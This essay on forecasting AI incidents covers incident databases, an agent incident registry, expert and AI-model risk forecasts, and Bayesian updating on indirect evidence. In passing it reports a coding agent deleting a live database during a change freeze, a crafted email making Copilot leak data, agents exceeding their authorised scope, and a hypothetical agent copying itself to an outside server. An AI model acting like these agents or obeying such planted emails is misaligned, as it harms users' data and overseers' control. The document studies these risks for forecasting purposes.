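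Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because state law requires companies testing them to report both collisions and miles driven. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the mileage to convert a count of self-driving incidents in the news into a rate per million miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly count was flat while the rate fell slightly. They conclude that the incidents were due to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. The mileage made it possible to check whether the cars became safer, but the fall was small enough to be chance (p = 0.274), so the evidence that they did is weak.

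### What incident databases contain

The best-known source of counts is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Stanford University's annual AI Index uses it to track the yearly total. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, collect the index's figures:

| Year | Reported incidents | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
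| 2023 | 149 | |
| 2024 | 233 | +56% |
| 2025 | 362 | +55% |

These totals are not final. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database also adds incidents to earlier years, and that its coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. Annual counts also depend heavily on the source. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news automatically in several languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

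The California collision reports, which are compulsory, also allow a rare check on a news-based database. Abraham and colleagues compared them with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had no self-driving incident in 54% of months, although companies reported at least one collision in every month. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199.

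That is a poor result, but it may overstate the problem for the example prediction. Most collisions are too minor to make the news, whereas $10 million of damage would probably lead to news coverage or a lawsuit. News-based counts are likely to be more complete for severe incidents than for minor ones, though there is no compulsory record of agent incidents to check this against.

### The Agent Incident Registry

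A registry devoted to agents fits the example more closely. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they looked for candidates with the same identifier, source, quotation, company and date, or a similar title, and a curator reviewed each possible match. Merging 115 duplicates left the 487 records.

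The merging rules combine several reports of one event into one record. They also treat a whole attack campaign as one record, however many victims it has, so the number of records doesn't measure victims or losses. If someone discloses a security flaw and criminals later exploit it, the exploitation gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises its own question of whether anyone suffered real harm.

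Only 184 of the registry's 487 records involve realised harm. One is from July 2025, when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but the registry counts this only as a demonstration because no customer is known to have been harmed.

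Realised harm appears in 38% of the registry's records, but that figure mostly reflects how many records of each kind the registry happened to collect, so it does not show how often agent failures hurt someone. Of the 285 records that come from researchers' demonstrations and from flaws disclosed to the companies responsible, only 5 involve realised harm. The other 202 are attacks seen in real use and failures that no attacker triggered, and 179 of those involve realised harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts cannot supply failure rates, because they have no figures for how many agents were running or how often.

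They also left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources gave them, so the registry cannot show what share of harmful incidents reach $10 million. It can still tell a forecaster which kinds of failure have already happened, and it provides a list of cases to check against the criteria. (The authors disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how the cases look.)

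Record counts can mislead even when the records are accurate. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find AI Incident Database records of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. It found two for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harmful cases behind those records rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 records described many people at once. Records therefore rose sixfold while estimated cases rose at least five-thousandfold, and neither figure shows how fast the harm itself grew.

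### A forecast of six to eleven times as many reports

In 2025, a team at an AI forecasting hackathon predicted that reported incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030. The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts that change over time, to annual totals from the AI Incident Database. They allowed the trend to change in 2021, gave recent years more weight and adjusted the results to prevent implausible falls. A second model divided each year's total among categories of risk. The median forecast for 2030 was 1,902 incidents, with a 90% range of roughly 1,250 to 2,500.

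The headline multiple depends on the starting point. The team divided its range by 215, which it described as the figure for 2025, but its table lists 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the median forecast for 2025. The rise would be about 4- to 8-fold from 302, or about 3.5- to 7-fold from the 362 that the AI Index later reported for 2025.

To test the model, the team made it forecast each of three past years using only earlier data.

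| Year | Model's forecast | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The model missed by an average of 15.7 incidents. A simple baseline, which scaled up the average of the previous three years, missed by 26.4. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, but its error in 2024 was so much larger than the model's that its average was worse. All three totals fell within the model's 90% ranges, but the team had adjusted the width of the ranges using those same three years, so this is not independent evidence that the ranges are wide enough. Success one year ahead is also weak evidence of accuracy five years ahead.

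Even if the forecast is right, it is a forecast of reports, which depend on disclosure as well as on events. With exposure included, the number of reports is roughly

exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported

If people used AI systems four times as much and journalists reported twice as large a share of incidents, reports would rise eightfold even if each use were as safe as before. Incidents themselves would rise fourfold, which matters to anyone preparing for them.

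The forecast also mostly covers other kinds of incident. Of the 1,902 incidents in the median forecast for 2030, 691 involve malicious use and 419 involve misinformation. Only 206 fall under system safety and failures, the category closest to the example prediction. These counts contain some error because MIT's tracker uses language models, not manual review, to classify the database's reports (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Multiplying the example prediction's rate by the projected growth would assume that $10 million agent incidents increase at the same rate as AI incidents overall, which include fake videos and chatbot errors.

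### Breaking the event into steps

An event that has never happened may consist of steps that have. The forecaster can estimate each step and multiply, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps have already occurred:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

Take one way in which the example prediction could come true: a software supplier's coding agent destroys data in its clients' systems. With invented figures, the steps might be:

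1. In 2027, at least one such agent takes an unauthorised, destructive action on a large client's live systems (50%).
2. If so, at least one of these actions does $10 million or more of direct damage (20%).
3. If so, a court, a government agency or the operator confirms it by 30 June 2028 (70%).

Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 7%. Some steps may have a usable record, but for others the forecaster may have to ask experts or study near misses.

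A common error is to treat linked steps as independent. If operators, courts and agencies publicly confirm only 20% of all destructive actions by agents, a forecaster who used that figure for the third step would get 2% instead of 7%. But most of those actions do little damage, and a client that has lost $10 million is far more likely to sue. The third step needs the confirmation rate for losses of that size. Links between steps can also lower the probability. A company that gives an agent access to its most valuable systems may supervise it more closely, which would make severe damage less likely than the record of ordinary accidents suggests.

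The other error is to leave out routes. A payment agent could send money to the wrong accounts, or an outsider could hijack an agent and turn it against another company. If these routes have probabilities of 4% and 3%, and all three routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (0.93 × 0.96 × 0.97) = 13.4%

The routes may also be linked, since one weakness in a popular model could cause all three kinds of failure. However they are linked, the total probability must be between 7%, the probability of the most likely route, and 14%, the sum of all three. A forecaster who stopped after estimating the coding agent route would have registered about half the total calculated by assuming the routes are independent.

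The match with the Jeffreys estimate doesn't support either figure, because the inputs are invented. Real forecasters can unintentionally produce the same agreement if they already know the count-based estimate and adjust the steps until their product looks reasonable. It is safer to write down the steps before calculating the count-based estimate.

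## How much weight do expert panels and AI forecasters deserve?

A forecaster who has no usable record for one of the steps can ask experts or AI models for a probability. Three exercises published in 2026 did this for AI disasters. One produced an estimate of 0.47% for the chance of a disaster by 2030, and another produced 21.5% for a single kind of risk. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the exercises counted as a disaster.

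### The expert panel

The 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) comes from the ninth survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Respondents most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The 277 experts who answered an earlier survey, *Wave 2* (2025), included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

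The panel also forecast when the event would happen. Assuming that it happens at some point, both the experts and the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. The institute also reports that both groups gave a 25% chance of an event by 2031, but doesn't repeat the assumption. If the assumption still applies, the experts' overall probability for 2031 is 25% of 62%, or 15.5%, and the superforecasters' is 17.5%. If it doesn't, the overall probability is 25% for both groups.

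The lower figures are much more plausible. Half of 62% is 31%, so on the other reading the experts' probability would reach 25% by 2031 and then rise only six points over the next four years. It would also be a coincidence for two groups with different totals to give the same overall figure for 2031. The 15.5% is still approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly what the median expert would have answered.

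The panel also estimated, under two scenarios, the probability of a much larger disaster in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probability of this disaster by 2050 is five times as high in the rapid scenario. Two forecasters who give 1% and 5% may therefore agree about how dangerous powerful AI would be and disagree only about when it will arrive.

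### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models on a dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). According to the dashboard, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation every week. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the launch announcement, lists four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the median of their forecasts.

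| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel's experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel's experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's four models, no scenario | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median, which is the average of the middle two, was 6%, so neither of those two was below 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore well below the other three.

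The four models' forecasts are not independent of one another, however. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes. They can also find the expert panel's published forecasts online, so their similar figures for 2030 don't independently confirm the panel's. The date of a reading matters too. In the *Financial Times* on 23 September, Harford gave AIRO's 2050 figure as less than 5%, while the institute had published 6% twelve days earlier.

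### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

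The highest average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21%, and 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. These figures are for a scenario in which governments and companies take no new measures aimed at AI.

The researchers warned against combining these probabilities, according to GlobeNewswire (2026), because the categories overlap and the risks may affect one another. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could fall under both of the top two categories. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but only if the risks were independent.

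### Can the panel and the Delphi study both be right?

| | Panel's major harm event | Catastrophe in the panel's and AIRO's forecasts | Delphi study's catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | At least 50 | About a tenth of humanity | More than 1 million |
| Financial loss | $100 billion | Not enough by itself | $100 billion or more |
| Other harm | Not enough by itself | Not enough by itself | Enough, for example a global loss of privacy |
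| What must cause it | One AI-driven event | AI as the direct cause | One kind of AI risk, through one event or several |
| New safety measures | No assumption | No assumption | None |
| Latest date | End of 2050 | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | September 2030 |
| Published figure | Median | Median | Mean |

Any single AI-driven event that kills a million people or does $100 billion of damage is also large enough for the panel's question. If the Delphi experts had considered only such events, their probability could not exceed the panel's for the same period without contradiction. But they gave 21.5% to one risk by 2030, while the panel gave about 15.5% to an event of any kind by 2031. At least six percentage points must come from differences in the questions or in how the researchers summarised the answers.

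Some of the difference could come from harms that the panel's question leaves out. An expert who feared "authoritarian lock-in" could assign points to the catastrophic level without expecting anyone to die. This is a good explanation for a risk such as concentration of power, which scored 18%, but a weaker one for weapons and cyberattacks, which mainly threaten lives and property.

Damage can also build up without any single disaster. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, asked how likely each level of harm was over five years, without specifying one event. During testing, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses in 2025, and five such years would exceed $100 billion. Only part of that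 crime involves AI, but an expert could reasonably expect the total to count.

The assumption about safety measures could explain the gap by itself. When the Delphi experts assumed that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, their probabilities for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%. The panel's forecast covers whatever governments actually do, so someone who expected a few new precautions could answer 15.5% without disagreeing with the Delphi experts about the danger.

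A panel's mean and median can differ. If six experts say 5% and four say 45%, the mean is 21% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the study's medians may be well below its means.

The two sets of figures are therefore compatible, but that isn't evidence that either is right. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, and some volunteered for the survey, so they may worry more than other experts do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that forecasters with proven records might be better calibrated. Earlier research found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. On the panel's smaller harm event, however, superforecasters gave 70% and experts 62%, so superforecasters aren't simply less worried about AI.

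### Asking for very small probabilities

Even with precautions, the Delphi experts gave each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The answer format may have raised these estimates. People dividing 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each, and anyone using whole points cannot choose a probability between zero and 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute met similar problems in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity in the tournament. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, an institute post about follow-up research, describes how people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them far too much weight when asked to think about them. Asking about such an event in a survey can therefore raise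 people's estimates of its probability.

The wording of a question also affects the forecasts people give. In a tournament-related survey of the public, answers differed greatly depending on whether the question asked for percentages or for odds such as "1 in 10,000". The size of the difference surprised the institute's own researchers. The versions also used different example probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the odds format and how much from the examples.

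Asking for percentages may inflate estimates of small probabilities because 1% feels like a small answer. Someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance but answers 1% has overstated it a hundredfold. Asking for odds can push estimates the other way if the question includes examples like lightning strikes, which make one in a million seem like a normal answer.

Experts may be less sensitive to wording because many have already thought about the question, but they can still anchor on a number they have seen. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were exactly 5%. A forecaster who consults experts should collect their first answers before showing them anyone else's. It also helps to ask half of them for percentages and half for odds, with the same examples, and to publish both results, because averaging them would hide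 even a tenfold difference.

The example prediction, at 13.4%, is less exposed to these errors, though one of its steps could still have a tiny probability. The errors matter a great deal for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. A change of wording could plausibly produce a larger difference than the one between the panel's 0.3% and the models' 0.47% for 2030.

### What ForecastBench shows about AI forecasters

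The case for trusting AIRO rests largely on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting. It uses only questions still open when a model answers, so the model cannot have seen the outcome in its training data. When the test began, superforecasters beat the best models (*ForecastBench*, 2024). Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead in October 2025.

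By July 2026 the gap between the top AI systems and superforecasters had become too small to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first among AI systems. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. These results are compatible with equal skill but don't prove it, since a modest difference could go undetected.

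The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams usually do better than individuals. The objection is reasonable, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the comparison.

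ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions cover series such as share prices and economic statistics, where a model can look up the history and calculate a base rate. Market questions come from prediction sites, and models can do well on them by copying the market price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices they received. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of them, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, had beaten the price. Matching a good market is useful, but forecasters have no well-tested market price to copy for the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity.

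The time horizon is another problem. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers are mostly the shortest-range ones. Success over weeks or months is weak evidence that forecasts for 2050 will be accurate, because a small error in the assumed rate of AI progress has decades to grow.

AIRO also includes conditional questions. Each model forecast how capable the leading AI would be in March 2027, then was told to assume a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Under that assumption, the models' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. When the institute tested conditional questions in 2025, AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Newer models may be better at conditional questions, but their parity on ordinary questions doesn't show that they are, so the 1.42 multiplier deserves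 less trust than the 0.47% estimate.

Cassi's system also differs from AIRO's. It breaks each question into smaller ones, filters recent information and combines several models' forecasts, whereas AIRO gives general-purpose models a simpler research tool. Both humans and AI models have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. If they are still underestimating it, and the panel is right that rapid progress makes catastrophe several times as likely, AIRO's probabilities may be too low.

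### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any published probability of human extinction from AI. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in 2026, considers three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

Past cases are the most familiar basis for a forecast. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. We can't learn from either whether developers will build an AI far more capable than humans or lose control of it.

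A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts, because the laws of physics govern an asteroid's path. No comparable theory describes how AI companies, governments and future AI systems will behave.

That leaves personal judgement, which may be no more than a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that stating a guess as a number makes it look more authoritative, because most probabilities people see come from tested methods. They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government that restricts the release of freely downloadable AI models burdens people who may reject the forecast, and owes them an explanation they could check.

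Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on superforecasters, has defended using reference classes even for events that look unique. A Greek exit from the euro had never happened, for example, but it could count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree but argue that extinction is far more unusual than any of Tetlock's examples.

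The economist Ezra Karger, who leads research at the institute, offered a different defence in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argued that people will go on discussing these risks, so it is useful to track how their beliefs change and which policies they expect to work. This is a good reason to collect the numbers, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose, but it doesn't answer their objection to governments treating the numbers as measurements.

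A stronger reply is that a government that ignores the number is still making a judgement, because doing nothing means acting as if the risk were small enough to accept. That is true, but it doesn't make an estimate of 5% more reliable than one of 0.5%. A government can explain which dangers it takes seriously and why, without claiming to know their probability that precisely.

In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The frameworks they cite include American guidelines for dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and study past failures, whereas the Delphi figures summarise beliefs. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The study is therefore better evidence of which risks worry specialists most than of whether a particular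 risk exceeds a legal limit.

### Smaller incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor exempt forecasting in general from their criticism, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. Most of their argument is weaker for an event like the example prediction, because forecasters have comparable past cases to start from and a judge will settle the prediction by the middle of 2028. The estimate still depends heavily on the choice of reference class and starting assumption, which moved it from 1.9% to 13.4% in the calculations above. That roughly sevenfold change is far larger than an insurer's 20%.

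Harford suggests that we might also learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, which people can observe. AIRO includes forecasts of such losses, so its models will build up a record. A good record would be a reason to trust the same models on similar losses. It would be a much weaker reason to trust them on extinction, which could happen in ways we would never see in smaller accidents.

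The panel's forecasts provide a rough check on the example prediction. A 15.5% chance between mid-2026 and the end of 2031 is about 3% a year, if the yearly chance is constant. The panel's financial threshold is ten thousand times the example's $10 million, so the example should have a higher probability. But the panel also counts deaths, and attacks by people using AI as a tool, which the example excludes. The 3% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the example, and is not a good reason to change its 13.4% probability.

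A forecaster who wants expert opinion on the example prediction would do better to give the experts its exact resolution criteria. Their answers belong in the register next to the count-based estimate, with the wording of the question and the spread of the answers. Averaging the experts' answers with the count-based estimate would make it harder to tell later which was more accurate.

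## How should a probability change when the evidence is indirect?

Suppose that shortly before 2027 a team of testers reports that AI agents often did things they had no permission to do. The report should raise the example prediction above 13.4%, but it is hard to say how far, because the testers didn't see a third party lose any money. Their result suggests that agents may also act without permission in ordinary use, and even agents that do so constantly might never cause a single loss of $10 million.

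Courts face the same difficulty. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* calls an inference "cascaded" when one or more stages separate the evidence from the fact at issue. For example, a witness of doubtful reliability testifies that the defendant was at the scene of a crime. The court has to judge whether the defendant was really there, and then how strongly being there suggests guilt. It would have to make the second judgment even if the witness were perfectly reliable.

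### From a test report to a $10 million loss

Let H be the example prediction coming true, I the intermediate fact that agents in ordinary use often exceed their authorised scope, and E the testers' adverse report. The forecaster needs four probabilities, and the values used here are invented.

| Probability | If the condition is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| That agents often exceed their scope (I), depending on H | 0.9 | 0.4 |
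| That the testers publish an adverse report (E), depending on I | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The 0.4 allows for the possibility that agents overstep constantly but only in small ways. The 0.3 allows for the possibility that the test tempts agents more than ordinary work does, so even well-behaved agents sometimes fail it.

An adverse report can come about whether or not I is true, so the forecaster adds the two possibilities together:

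$$P(E \mid H) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$$

$$P(E \mid \text{not } H) = 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.50$$

The likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.50 = 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 0.155 to 0.232, and the probability from 13.4% to 18.8%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. In 10,000 imagined cases, the example prediction comes true in 1,340, and 1,005 of those have an adverse report. Of the other 8,660 cases, 4,330 also have an adverse report. So 1,005 of the 5,335 cases with an adverse report, or 18.8%, end in a $10 million incident.

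The report is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely if agents often overstep as if they don't. This ratio measures how well the test detects overstepping. Multiplying the odds of H by it would give a probability of about 29%, but would ignore the chance that agents overstep without causing a large loss.

### The ceiling set by the intermediate fact

If the forecaster knew for certain that agents often exceed their scope, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 and the probability would be 25.8%. A report that bears on H only through I cannot raise the forecast above 25.8%.

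"Only through I" has an exact meaning: once we know whether I is true, H makes no further difference to the chance of the report. In symbols, P(E | I, H) = P(E | I), and likewise when I is false. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(H \mid I, E) = \frac{P(E \mid I, H)\,P(H \mid I)}{P(E \mid I)} = P(H \mid I)$$

so anyone who already knows I learns nothing more about H from the report. The same holds for "not I". Splitting the probability of H according to whether I is true therefore gives

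$$P(H \mid E) = P(I \mid E)\,P(H \mid I) + P(\text{not } I \mid E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } I)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of P(H | I) and P(H | not I), so it always lies between them. In the example, P(H | I) is 25.8% and P(H | not I) is 2.5%, so the forecast must stay between those values, however alarming or reassuring a report about I is.

Improving the test soon stops raising the forecast much. If an adverse report were ten times as likely when agents often overstep as when they don't, the forecast would reach 23.4%, and at a hundred times as likely, it would reach 25.6%. To raise the forecast much further, the forecaster needs evidence about something else, such as how much damage an agent does when it oversteps.

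A real report may well contain evidence that bears on H by another route. If the testers also mention that companies have started letting agents approve large payments, for example, the ceiling of 25.8% no longer applies to the report as a whole. The forecaster can then name a second intermediate fact and estimate its effect separately.

### Jeffrey's rule

The calculation so far requires the forecaster to say how likely the report was under each possibility. Sometimes forecasters can't do that, but can say what they believe after reading the report. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's standard example, someone sees a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes fairly confident of its colour, but can't state exactly what the light showed.

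Jeffrey's rule starts from the new belief about the intermediate fact. Before the report, the probability that agents often exceed their scope was

$$P(I) = 0.134 \times 0.9 + 0.866 \times 0.4 = 0.467$$

After reading it, suppose the forecaster puts that probability at 0.700. The rule takes the two probabilities of H from the previous section and weights them by the new belief:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = 0.700 \times 25.8\% + 0.300 \times 2.5\% = 18.8\%$$

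This matches the earlier answer because Bayes' rule gives I a probability of 0.700 after an adverse report (0.467 × 0.8 divided by 0.5335, the overall chance of such a report). A forecaster who set that probability at 0.8 by intuition would get 21.2%.

The rule works only if the report changes the probability of I without changing the probability of H given I or given not-I. Wagner calls this the rigidity condition in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. The ceiling depends on the same condition, and the report about large payments would violate it.

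### Pearl's virtual evidence

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence, the forecaster instead states the strength of the evidence, which is how much more likely it is if I is true than if I is false. Here that ratio is 8 to 3, and the forecaster multiplies the odds of I by it. The odds rise from 0.876 to 2.34, which is a probability of 0.700, and the probability of H is again 18.8%.

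Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so the forecaster doesn't have to assign a probability to every transcript the testers might have produced. A forum comment, *Virtual evidence requires probability functions to take arguments*, points out that these likelihoods come from outside the probability model and are not among those it predefines. This is convenient for vague evidence, such as an engineer's uneasy remark about a new AI model, but it also means the forecaster can't use the probability model to check the ratio.

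Chan and Darwiche (2003) analysed both methods in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*. They wrote that the methods differ in how a person specifies the evidence, as quoted in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018). With Jeffrey's rule, the person states the evidence's effect on their belief, which depends partly on what they believed before, whereas with Pearl's method they state only the strength of the evidence. If the two inputs match, as 0.700 and 8 to 3 do, both methods give the same answer.

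"We're 80% sure" is ambiguous unless the speaker says what kind of probability it is. Jacobs gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have. A test detects it in 90% of those who have it and gives a false positive in 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure it is positive.

If the 80% is the reader's final belief that the result is positive, Jeffrey's rule puts the chance of disease at about 12%. If it only means that what the reader saw favours a positive result by 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, Pearl's method gives about 3%. The first figure is higher because only about 6% of results are positive to begin with, so reaching a final belief of 80% takes evidence that favours a positive result by about 64 to 1.

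The mistake would be small in the example prediction because the intermediate fact starts at 46.7%, close to the 50% at which the two readings coincide. An 80% claim about I leads to 21.2% under Jeffrey's rule and 20.6% under Pearl's method. But a forecaster following a rare intermediate fact, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server, could be wrong by a factor of four, as in the medical case. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) also found in experiments that misreading uncertain evidence can greatly change the results.

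Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct a belief to fit a new state of affairs and Pearl's to add information to what one already believes. He admits that this is vague and doesn't claim to have settled which rule is right in general. When the evidence is a report from other people, the forecaster can usually ask them whether their 80% includes everything they knew beforehand. If it does, using it in Jeffrey's rule replaces the forecaster's own view of I with theirs. That may be wise if they know much more, but the forecaster should do it knowingly.

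### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Critics of Jeffrey's rule object that its results can depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster reads an adverse report and sets P(I) to 0.70, then reads a mildly reassuring one and sets it to 0.60. The example prediction ends at 16.5%. A colleague who reads the same reports in reverse order, and uses the same figure for each, sets P(I) to 0.60 and then to 0.70, and the prediction ends at 18.8%.

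Wagner's paper sets out the reply that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap made to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The forecaster's 0.60 reflects both reports and everything the forecaster knew before reading them. Someone who had read only the reassuring report would be unlikely to arrive at 0.60 too, so copying the figure misrepresents the evidence in that report.

In 1978, the philosopher Hartry Field worked out that the colleague should instead copy the ratio of the new odds to the old. The adverse report multiplied the odds of I by 8/3, or about 2.67. The reassuring report lowered them from 2.34 to 1.5, a ratio of 0.64. If the colleague starts with P(I) at 0.467 and multiplies the odds by 0.64 first, P(I) falls to 0.36. Multiplying the odds by 2.67 then raises it to 0.60. The order of the reports no longer matters because multiplication gives the same result either way.

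The update has to be expressed as a ratio of new to old odds. Jeffrey tried to simplify Field's method by using the ratio of new to old probabilities, but Wagner shows with an example that the intermediate step can then produce probabilities that don't add up to one. The adverse report raised P(I) from 0.467 to 0.700, which multiplied the probability by 1.5 and the odds by 8/3. A reader who already put P(I) at 0.8 couldn't multiply it by 1.5, since that would give 1.2. Multiplying that reader's odds of 4 by 8/3 gives a probability of about 0.91.

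If a register records only "revised to 18.8%", later readers cannot tell what each report contributed. Recording the odds ratio for the intermediate fact lets them recombine the evidence or remove a report that turns out to be wrong.

### When a second report is old news

Critics also objected that if Field's ratio for an observation is always the same, repeating the observation should drive the probability towards certainty. In the example, reading the adverse report a second time would raise P(I) from 70% to 86%, and a third time to 94%, though the forecaster learns nothing from rereading it. The ratio has to measure what the forecaster learned rather than what they looked at, so the second reading has a ratio of 1.

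Forecasters often count two articles about the same test as separate evidence. If a second report only repeats the first, the example prediction should stay at 18.8%, no matter how many outlets carry the story.

Now suppose that a different team tests the agents with its own methods. The two reports are independent in the sense that, once we know whether agents often overstep, one team's result tells us nothing about the other's. The probability of two adverse reports is then

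$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid H) = 0.9 \times 0.8^2 + 0.1 \times 0.3^2 = 0.585$$

$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid \text{not } H) = 0.4 \times 0.8^2 + 0.6 \times 0.3^2 = 0.310$$

The combined likelihood ratio is 1.89, and the forecast rises to 22.6%.

A second adverse report multiplies the odds by only 1.26, because after the first the forecaster already thinks I is 70% likely and the second is less surprising. Multiplying the original odds by 1.5 twice would give 25.8%, which is too high. Although the teams worked independently, their reports are independent given I but not given H, because both depend on whether I is true.

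With these figures, the wrong answer for two reports happens to equal the ceiling, as if the reports had proved the intermediate fact. Multiplying by 1.5 a third time would give 34.3%, well above what any evidence about I could justify. The correct figure for three independent adverse reports is 24.5%. The safe procedure is to combine all the reports about I first, then calculate the probability of H from the result.

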